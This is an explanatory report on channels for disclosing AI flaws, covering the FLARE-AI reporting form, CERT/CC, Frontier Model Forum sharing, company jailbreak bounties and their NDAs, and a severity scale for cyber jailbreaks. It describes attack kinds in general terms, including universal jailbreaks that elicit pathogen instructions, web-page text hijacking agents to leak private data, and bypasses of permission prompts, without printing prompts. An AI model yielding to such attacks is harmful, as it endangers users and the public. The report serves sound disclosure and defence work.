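A form with more fields does not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields and covers 11 of the kinds of information on the researchers' checklist, while OpenAI's content form has at least 12 fields and covers eight.

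Longpre and colleagues identify five problems from the comparison and their interviews: channels are hard to find, it is unclear which flaws they accept, they collect inconsistent information, their operators rarely coordinate, and few channels give guidance on illegal material. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database's form includes guidance for reports involving child sexual abuse material, although Google has a separate route for illegal content.

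Some of the inconsistencies could delay a repair. Organizations that receive reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. A jailbreak circulating on social media needs attention the same day, while one that only the reporter knows about can wait a little. Yet only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question. Organizations also classify harms differently, so their staff can't easily combine reports from several databases to see whether the same flaw keeps appearing.

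The survey probably makes reporting look easier than it is. The researchers chose well-known systems, and the only developers among them are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the table cannot show how many AI companies have no form. The table also includes the OECD's framework, which had no public form, though some governments, such as the Dutch, use it internally. The AI Incident Database mainly collects events that have already appeared in the news, and sending an unfixed jailbreak to a public database could amount to publishing it.

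The comparison also predates some newer channels, including a program that Anthropic set up in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

### What reporters and recipients wanted

Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not SpaceXAI. The rest came from coordinators, incident databases, bounty companies, and safety and policy organizations.

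People who find flaws wanted a short form and warned that too many required questions would put reporters off, while people who receive reports wanted details that would help them reproduce the flaw and send it to the right team. Some developers also asked for the reporter's country, because they have duties under European law that depend on it.

Academics pointed out that outsiders often cannot say what caused a flaw, which recipients would like to know. Someone using a hosted chatbot can see that it flatters delusional users, but can't tell whether its training data or its hidden instructions are the cause. The academics also objected to rating severity on a single scale, since a little flattery may harm one person only slightly and still be serious when millions of people use the chatbot.

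A small change to the draft form shows how nervous reporters can be. Its "Policy violations" section was for listing the rules that the flaw broke. Some people thought this heading sounded like an admission that they had broken the rules themselves, so the researchers changed it to "Potential policy violations".

### One flaw, several companies

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking questions such as "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". For a jailbreak, the list of people to tell can be long. One that works on Anthropic's model Claude may concern Anthropic, companies that build Claude into products such as the code editor Cursor, and rival developers whose models are vulnerable to the same prompt.

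Someone who sent the jailbreak to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) and CERT/CC would have to complete at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same information. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. They did not time anyone, but the estimate is plausible for a reporter who also has to read each organization's rules. This gives unpaid volunteers a good reason to report to only one company.

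A company that receives a report will probably not warn other developers. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to competition. A developer that passes on a jailbreak spends staff time making a rival's product safer, and it may have to admit that its own model had the same weakness. It also may not know which rivals are affected. To find out, its staff would have to try the jailbreak on other companies' models, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid without permission.

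Caution can also be a legitimate reason not to forward a report. A jailbreak that produces working instructions for a chemical weapon becomes more dangerous with each person who has a copy, and a company that forwards one can't control who reads it.

### CERT/CC and AI reports

A coordinator can pass on a warning without these competitive worries. CERT/CC has begun to handle AI flaws alongside ordinary software bugs. In April 2025, it published a Vulnerability Note on two jailbreaks whose wording worked unchanged on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

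Reporters often notify only one vendor, as Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute told Carnegie Mellon University. Expecting them to check every other product would be unreasonable, since they may not know which model a product runs on, let alone have accounts with every company.

The institute's solution is to have its own specialists check the reports. Reports, including those from FLARE-AI, arrive through VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC, reporters and vendors work on cases together. CERT/CC's analysts review them with the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team before deciding whether to contact other companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a note, so that companies nobody thought to contact can learn of it.

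This works best for flaws that resemble software vulnerabilities. With a jailbreak, it is less clear what counts as a fix, so it is harder for CERT/CC to decide when a case is over. CERT/CC also can only ask a developer to act. Its main leverage is that it can publish the flaw, but publishing the details of a jailbreak that still works could help attackers more than users.

According to Longpre and colleagues, AI researchers know even less about these coordinators than about the developers' own forms, and are much less aware of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts are. So the organizations best equipped to handle a flaw in several companies' models may not hear of it.

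### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Some of the largest developers also have a private arrangement for warning each other. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI was not a member.

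In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides this information into three categories: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into a company's systems; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

Outsiders know little about how well this works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety risks, with unclear details of implementation and use. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their models.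 It gave no figures for how many jailbreaks they had shared, how long sharing took or how many they had fixed as a result.

The update does mention a legal and technical system for exchanging information confidentially while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. These requirements make it hard for one company to simply email another, and the Forum has apparently found a way to meet them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the system heavily and to publish how much they use it.

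Anthropic may share a reported jailbreak with Google through the Forum, but the person who reported it can't count on that. If the jailbreak also works on Grok, she should tell SpaceXAI herself. The Forum said it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. Companies would probably not share a report about a biased hiring assistant this way, because the agreement concentrates on large-scale dangers.

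The Forum has also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how broadly it works and how easily someone could use it. If companies adopted it, one developer could tell another how urgent a report is without first explaining its own scale.

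### Filing a report with FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect existing reporting channels, not replace them. People who only need to know where to send a report can use its list of 15 reporting systems. The list explains when to use each system, and users can sort it by the kinds of flaw the systems accept.

To file a report, she goes through up to eight steps, beginning with three yes-or-no questions:

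1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If she answers yes to the question about abuse material, the site refers her to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The other two answers determine the type of report. A flaw that an attacker could use but that has not yet hurt anyone is a vulnerability, so the poison jailbreak would be one. The biased hiring assistant is a real-world incident if applicants have already lost interviews because of it, and a hazard if the employer found the bias before using the tool. Harm that involves an attacker is a security incident.

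The reporter then gives the affected system and, if she wants, her contact details. Later steps cover the flaw's effects, a description and any evidence. She sees only questions that fit her earlier answers, and she can choose "unknown" where she lacks the technical knowledge. Six fields are required, and she can complete up to 30. The core of the finished report is the system, the type of flaw, the description, the effects, the date and an identifier for the reporter.

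Some of the most useful information in a flaw report is optional, including the steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on how often it occurs. Without them, a developer might wrongly dismiss a jailbreak that works only some of the time, but requiring them would shut out people who saw the flaw only once. The person filing the report can also add a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs but reveals which account was used, even if the report leaves out the person's name.

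The site turns her answers into a machine-readable file with a standard label for each piece of information. Software at the receiving organization can then sort the report without anyone retyping it. The researchers' sample report describes an attack that extracted part of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The sample is labeled high severity and includes a plan to publish within 30 days.

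Labels can also be misleading. The sample report lists "GPT-3.5-Turbo" as the affected system, but according to its description, the attack extracted parts of two other OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. A person reading the whole report would probably notice the mismatch, but software that sorts reports by label would file it under the wrong model.

In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and chooses who should get it. The site preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on her answers, but she makes the final choice. By default, the site keeps no copy of the report, so a hacker who broke in would not find a collection of unfixed jailbreaks.

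Someone reporting a jailbreak should check the suggested recipients carefully. Public databases are meant to receive only information fit for publication, while developers get the full technical details. If the jailbreak itself were entered in a public field, it could spread before the developer blocked it.

### Whether it leads to more fixes

FLARE-AI went online as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. According to the announcement by Zhu and colleagues, it could then deliver reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For other organizations, it gave the reporter a file and a list of places to send it, so she didn't have to write the report again but still had to send it herself.

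Nobody has shown that the tool increases the number of reports or shortens the time to a fix. The FLARE-AI paper leaves both questions to future research, and its team does not appear to have published usage figures since the launch. In trials, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which helped identify confusing terms and missing options. But these participants were experienced and the team had asked them to file a report, so the trials could not show whether someone who would otherwise have stayed silent or posted on social media would use the form.

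Making reports easier to send could also overwhelm reviewers. Apple has limited how many bug reports each researcher can submit and imposed a 30-day waiting period because it was receiving many poor AI-generated reports. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the Italian company Bynario then found a serious flaw in macOS but could not report it because Apple had blocked it from submitting more reports. Bynario's chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. Apple later contacted the company.

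A form that sends one report to many organizations could spread the same problem to all of them. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that people might submit many versions of one jailbreak with slightly different prompts, and suggested using software that recognizes reports with similar meanings. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists expect the platform to have trouble filtering out irrelevant reports, and say it will need support from bodies with enough authority to confirm which cases are valid.

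Had FLARE-AI existed in October 2025, Barton-Cooper could have sent his jailbreak to both SpaceXAI and CERT/CC, an independent organization. SpaceXAI might still not have replied, but CERT/CC could have followed up. Having a second recipient seems a more solid advantage than the time the form saves, at least for serious flaws, although it depends on CERT/CC having the staff to take the case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it relies on developers choosing to take part. They would like it to lead to an independent clearinghouse.

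### Legal duties to report incidents

Some laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but these duties mostly don't help an outsider who has found a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority, within a set time after the event. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and such duties often don't cover a jailbreak that has not yet led to harm.

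These rules could be broader. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses reports of near misses, in which something went wrong without causing harm. It also covers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. A channel for near misses could accept a report of a jailbreak before anyone uses it in an attack.

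California's 2025 law on advanced AI models already goes slightly beyond a duty on companies by providing for members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most jailbreaks would not meet the law's definition of such an incident, so this route would rarely suit a researcher who wants a flaw fixed before it causes harm. FLARE-AI does not solve this problem, because it does not prepare reports in the form that particular regulators require.

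A US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them, according to El Destape. This would give outsiders one official format for reports and perhaps one official place to send them. Whether flaws got fixed as a result would depend on whether developers had to respond to the reports.

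## What reporting programs accept, and the secrecy they require

The rules of a company's reporting program determine whether its staff will assess a report, whether the finder gets paid, and whom else she may tell. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their main bug bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate programs for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

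### Programs that exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty covers flaws in the company's websites, apps and servers. In the November 2025 version of the rules, OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and up to $20,000 for the worst. A researcher could claim a reward for finding a way to read strangers' conversations, but not for a jailbreak, such as getting ChatGPT to write malware. The exclusion appears under a warning that begins "STOP. READ THIS.", presumably because many people had submitted jailbreaks anyway. OpenAI asks researchers to report problems with model behavior through a separate form, and it extends the program's safe harbor to research on model behavior that follows the same rules.

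The exclusion dates from the bounty's launch in 2023, when TechTarget quoted the same wording. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers, so a finder can't expect the company to create a public catalog entry that would alert others.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that doesn't count as a security vulnerability. Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites or sending email. A report could qualify if it shows that text on a web page can hijack someone's agent and make it leak private information. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade an account ban. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500 and OpenAI decides the amount.

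OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. This gives its analysts something they can reproduce, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If text on a popular page hijacked 20 percent of the agents that read it, and 1,000 did, the attacker would control about 200, yet the report would not qualify. Luck can also decide cases near the limit. If an attack really works 60 percent of the time, an analyst who tries it ten times has about a one in six chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

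Jailbreaks are out of scope in this program too. OpenAI's examples are rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. Few people would expect OpenAI to pay for reports of these, but the exclusion also covers serious cases. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks rarely have such steps, and an outsider who can't see how the model works would struggle to suggest any.

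Google announced a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had by then earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products, and that the new bounty excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Longpre and colleagues describe a narrower exclusion, in which Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three, and sends violations of its content rules elsewhere. Both accounts could be right if Google accepts prompt attacks that cause a security problem, such as data theft, and rejects those that only produce forbidden text.

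Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks as well and focus on traditional problems, such as access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI has the safety mailbox that Barton-Cooper tried, but he and Gleave name no equivalent at Meta. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, which graded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind C+ on risk assessment, Meta D+ and SpaceXAI D-. Those grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they are only weak evidence of how a company treats a jailbreak report.

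Anthropic's public bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company invites people to report them by email with enough detail to replicate the problem. It has accepted such reports by email since at least 2024, when it announced its first invitation-only jailbreak bounty. Its bounty rules and its disclosure policy give different email addresses for these reports.

Anthropic mentions no NDA for people who send an email, so in its case Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the private programs has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. But Anthropic may not answer the email. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, since they are out of scope.

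### Private bounties for biology

OpenAI's first biology bounties were short. One, opened in July 2025, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got a model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry (OpenAI, 2025). The next, for GPT-5, took applications for only three weeks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five biology questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, a programming tool. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

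In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers can now apply at any time by giving their name, affiliation and experience, but OpenAI still chooses who takes part.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also ongoing and open by application. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the filters on the company's most advanced model. Participants receive free access to a version of the model for testing and a list of harmful biology questions that the jailbreak must get it to answer. They avoid two problems that other testers face, paying for prompts and attacking a model without the company's permission.

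Both programs' current rules cover only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them as CBRN programs. A universal jailbreak that produces instructions for chemical weapons would probably work on the biology questions too, so its finder could still claim a reward. A jailbreak that worked only on chemical, radiological or nuclear questions would apparently earn nothing at either company.

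### An open program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has much looser rules for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It set up a program for reporting them in its model Claude Fable 5 after the US government suspended access to it over an alleged jailbreak of this kind. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders may publish their report once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

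Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this program is open while the biology program is closed because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, since Anthropic badly needed to reassure the government. But the two subjects also differ in a way that could justify different rules, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for people who are vulnerable to a disease. In explaining its cyber safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's view that responsibly publishing a software vulnerability helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix.

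The table compares the three programs that accept serious jailbreaks.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing after a fix | Only with consent | Only with consent | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
| Warning another developer | No published exception to the NDA | No published exception to the NDA | Yes |
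| Warning a government | No published exception to the NDA | No published exception to the NDA | No NDA to prevent it |

### Why companies leave jailbreaks out

OpenAI's main reason is that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google makes a similar point about long-term work. A bounty program has to define what it pays for, and jailbreaks are hard to count as separate flaws. If a developer trains its model to refuse a jailbreak and the finder gets past the refusal by rewording the prompt, it is hard to decide whether she has found a second flaw or the first one again.

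Yet OpenAI offers $50,000 for a jailbreak in biology, which is no easier to fix than one in another subject, so it must find some jailbreak reports useful. A more convincing explanation for not rewarding others is that a company can closely study a few extreme cases but can't pay for every way of making a chatbot misbehave.

Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. This is a good reason for more reporting, but it also supports the companies' worry about cost. A hundred rewards of $35,000 would cost $3.5 million, and someone would have to check every entry.

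Companies already limit this problem in their ordinary bounties. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a vulnerability and gives one reward for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. In May 2026 it was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. A jailbreak program could do the same, so that the company would hear about each new technique without paying for each variation.

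Weak reports are another burden. Anthropic's rules require a working demonstration and let the company close reports from AI systems or automated scanners if the reported flaw proves false or merely theoretical. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures for weak reports in its program rules, so outsiders can't judge how heavy the burden is. Apple's limits on submissions suggest that weak reports are a real problem for software. The problem could be worse for jailbreaks, because anyone can type one and an expert has to check whether an answer about biology is correct.

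The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that was already online. A company can reasonably decline to pay for such reports. But someone has to decide what counts as already available, and a model that collects scattered facts into a usable plan may add danger even if every fact is public.

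### What the agreements forbid

OpenAI's biology NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (completions are the model's answers). Under Anthropic's published rules, participants may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

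A participant can therefore tell people that she tested Claude but not whether she succeeded. If Anthropic announced that its filters had held up well, a participant who knew otherwise would need the company's consent to say so publicly. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, use and publish everything she submits.

Neither company's published terms give a date when the secrecy ends. For ordinary security flaws, however, OpenAI requires finders to keep the details confidential until its security team permits disclosure, which the team aims to do within 90 days of the report. A finder still needs permission after 90 days, but she has some idea of how long she will wait.

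Anthropic's rules on warning other developers conflict. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. But its list of what biology participants may disclose has no exception for such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the position legally ambiguous. A cautious participant who wanted to warn Google of a danger in its product would have to ask Anthropic first, which would give Anthropic a say in when a competitor learns of it.

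Officials are not on the list either. A 2016 US law protects people from trade secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to the government. But a company whose model can be jailbroken isn't necessarily breaking the law, so a participant could not count on that protection. Anthropic or OpenAI might readily let her speak to officials if she asked.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA just to point out an organization's faults, especially when it may not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite critical comments about OpenAI's program on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter was interested in the work but thought the NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away. The companies could count and publish how many accepted applicants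 declined to sign, which would reveal nothing dangerous.

### How much secrecy weapons material needs

The case for keeping parts of a biology report secret is strong, even after a fix. The prompt may still work on other companies' models, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. A correct answer about making a pathogen remains dangerous even after the developer fixes its model. The test questions are sensitive too, because a reader could infer from them which steps experts think an attacker would need help with. Attackers look for this kind of material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

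So Anthropic's ban on revealing resolved jailbreaks serves to protect other companies' models as well as its own reputation. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude could still work on a model whose developer doesn't know about the jailbreak.

But much of what the NDAs cover carries no such risk. Suppose a participant wrote, after the fix, that she had found a universal jailbreak for biology in March and that the company had blocked it in May. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful. Lawmakers would learn that the safeguards had failed and that the repair took about two months, and competitors would know to check their own models. Before the fix, even this statement could encourage people to look for the jailbreak, which justifies secrecy until the flaw is fixed but not permanently.

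An NDA also binds only the people who sign it, so someone else who finds the same jailbreak can post or sell it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may have reason to sell one on the black market. If strict terms keep some testers out of the private programs, the companies may learn of fewer of the jailbreaks that exist.

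### Who judges severity

OpenAI uses Bugcrowd's published rating system as the starting point for its ordinary bounty. It may change a rating at its sole discretion, but it promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades one. Its biology program has a simpler test, which is whether a prompt gets answers to all the questions. OpenAI decides on any smaller award for partial success. Anthropic grades biology jailbreaks on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It applies its "sole criteria and discretion" and an internal rubric that participants can't use to check their grades.

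A developer that grades a report on its own model has a reason to grade it low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines the claim. Their argument is reasonable, but they don't identify a case in which a company demonstrably graded a jailbreak too low. In Gleave's experience, developers dispute the severity of his organization's findings, which could mean that the developers understate the danger or that the testers overstate it. Testers also benefit from a high grade, which brings them money and credit.

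A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one for cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

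- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of targets or types of attack it works on. A jailbreak that helps with only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort someone who knows the jailbreak needs to turn it into a working attack.
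- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The four scores add up to a starting level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

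Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every security scanner detects it.

The ban on lowering a level stops a company from quietly discounting an embarrassing result at the end, but the company can still choose low scores at the start because it does the scoring. Comparisons with existing tools leave the most room for this. If the same jailbreak works on models from several companies, each could argue that the jailbreak adds little because attackers could use a competitor's model. The draft does not clearly rule out that argument.

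Discoverability causes a different problem, because a jailbreak scores lower if the researcher keeps it confidential than if she posts it online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that used the score to set rewards or repair deadlines would penalize the more careful researchers.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it assessed the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension. In its post on restoring the model, it wrote that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no abilities unique to its most powerful class of models.

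The company had an interest in that conclusion. But it named the models it had compared, so anyone with the original report could repeat the test. It also reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon, though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and so was not a neutral reviewer. The biology program's published rules don't provide for any outside review.

CJS covers only cyberattacks. A scale for biology would need different criteria, and it would have to describe dangerous output without explaining how to produce it.

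### Does fear of lawsuits reward silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits leads developers to ignore reports, but they base this on legal scholars' warning about a slightly different problem, that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks. A company can decide whether to write a risk assessment but not whether someone emails it a report, and ignoring that report carries legal risks of its own.

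The argument works better for one decision, whether to confirm in writing that a report is correct. A message from the developer agreeing that its model gave usable weapons instructions would help a plaintiff much more than an automated acknowledgment. A company lawyer might well advise staff to fix the flaw and say as little as possible. The finder then couldn't tell whether anyone had read her report.

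Judges can order people to hand over confidential documents, so a report covered by an NDA could still end up in court. But the NDA would make an injured person less likely to learn of the report and request it.

So far this argument rests only on reasoning about incentives, and the companies' behavior doesn't clearly support it. OpenAI at first supported the bill to limit liability for mass harm, while Anthropic lobbied against it. Yet both pay outsiders to report biology jailbreaks, which creates records of them. Two companies are too few to test the theory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't have stronger evidence, such as internal messages released in a lawsuit or a comparison of how quickly companies answered reports before and after a change in liability law.

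### One jailbreak, four developers

Suppose a biologist finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI to give instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. She used ordinary accounts and doesn't belong to any bounty program.

| Developer | Where she can send it | What she has to sign | Whom else she may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The form for model behavior | No NDA | Unclear; the safe harbor depends on rules that require confidentiality until OpenAI agrees |
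| OpenAI, if it accepts her application | The biology bounty | NDA | Nobody without consent |
| Anthropic | Email | No NDA | Other affected developers; Anthropic asks to agree on timing before she tells the public |
| Anthropic, if it accepts her application | The biology bounty | NDA | Nobody without consent |
| Google | Feedback buttons or a legal complaint form, neither suited to describing the method | No NDA | No bounty rule limits her, since jailbreaks are out of scope |
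| SpaceXAI | Email | No NDA | No NDA limits her |

The entry for Anthropic's email route reflects the most favorable reading of its policy. The passage that lets researchers warn other companies covers vulnerabilities in general, but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so the permission may not cover them. The researcher can reduce the risk by telling Google only about Google's model, without mentioning that Claude has the same weakness.

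If she joins Anthropic's program first, its NDA may prevent her from warning the other three companies or entering the jailbreak in OpenAI's bounty. She could then probably collect the full $85,000 from both programs only if Anthropic agreed.

The public would be better off if she notified all four companies on the same day through the open routes and applied to the bounties afterwards. But this could cost her money, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and it's unclear from its published terms whether one she has already emailed to the company would count.

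She can send only the prompt to the four inboxes, which is enough for a developer to reproduce the problem, and keep the pathogen instructions until someone arranges a secure way to receive them. Google and SpaceXAI are the most likely to leave her without a useful reply. In that case she could ask CERT/CC to contact them, perhaps through FLARE-AI, as long as she hasn't already signed an NDA that forbids it. If the jailbreak also worked on a Meta model, she would have to find her own way to reach the right team.

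### Changes a developer could make alone

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover only harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time. This would remove most of the biologist's difficulties with few drawbacks. Anthropic's cyber program already gives researchers similar freedom without an NDA.

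The main risk is that a general description could reveal the method. The developer could review the text before publication, with a short deadline and no power to remove mere criticism. Warning other developers also gives more people a working jailbreak, so the exception should cover only warnings to the security or safety teams of companies whose models are affected.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. A published rubric could show attackers what a developer considers dangerous, but the developer can still keep the test questions secret, as an examination board does. The two also propose that an independent expert be able to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include such cases in published statistics. The appeals process seems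 more valuable than the rubric, because a company can misapply a public rubric if nobody checks its work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also call for programs that run all year. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI had largely met this demand before the article appeared in August 2026. Anthropic already described its program as ongoing in March, and OpenAI made the same change on July 9. But both companies can still reject applicants, and neither program accepts the full range of dangerous subjects that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want covered.

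### A clearinghouse or a panel

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modeled partly on CERT/CC. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each report against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. After an embargo, it would pay the finder a reward and help them publish. It would also publish statistics for each model, including how long fixes took.

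The biologist would then need to make one report and sign at most one agreement, and no developer would grade its own model. But a clearinghouse with a collection of working jailbreaks for biological weapons would be a target for spies and criminals, so it should delete prompts and answers as soon as the developers have finished with them. Identity checks would make the system harder for attackers to exploit, but they would also shut out people who want to report anonymously because they broke a developer's terms.

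Counts of reported jailbreaks could mislead, because a company that invites thousands of people to attack its model will probably have more of them than one that discourages testing, even if its model is safer. The time a company takes to fix them would be a fairer measure. Even so, a company that published its figures when its competitors didn't would look worse than they did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave address a similar problem with a shared severity scale by suggesting that each developer promise to adopt it if its competitors do.

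The independent panel that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed in 2024 would have a smaller role. Developers would still receive reports, and the panel would step in only when a developer and a reporter disagreed about whether the behavior was a flaw.

Most reports would never reach a panel, so it would cost less than a clearinghouse and fewer people would see dangerous material. It would suit the case of the biased hiring assistant well, since that dispute is about what the tool should do and whether the evidence is good enough. It would help the biologist less, because all four developers would presumably agree that their models should not explain how to make a pathogen. Her problem is reaching them and getting them to act. A panel can only review decisions that companies have made, so to help people whose reports go unanswered, it would have to treat silence as a rejection after a fixed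 period, perhaps 30 days.

The two ideas could work together, with a clearinghouse for dangerous jailbreaks that affect several companies and a panel for disputes about everything else.

### Who would pay, and who could compel a fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the rewards. Staff could cost more than the rewards, since the clearinghouse would need specialists who can tell a working recipe from one that is plausible but wrong. CERT/CC already turns down some valid reports because it lacks staff. The clearinghouse would also need secure computers.

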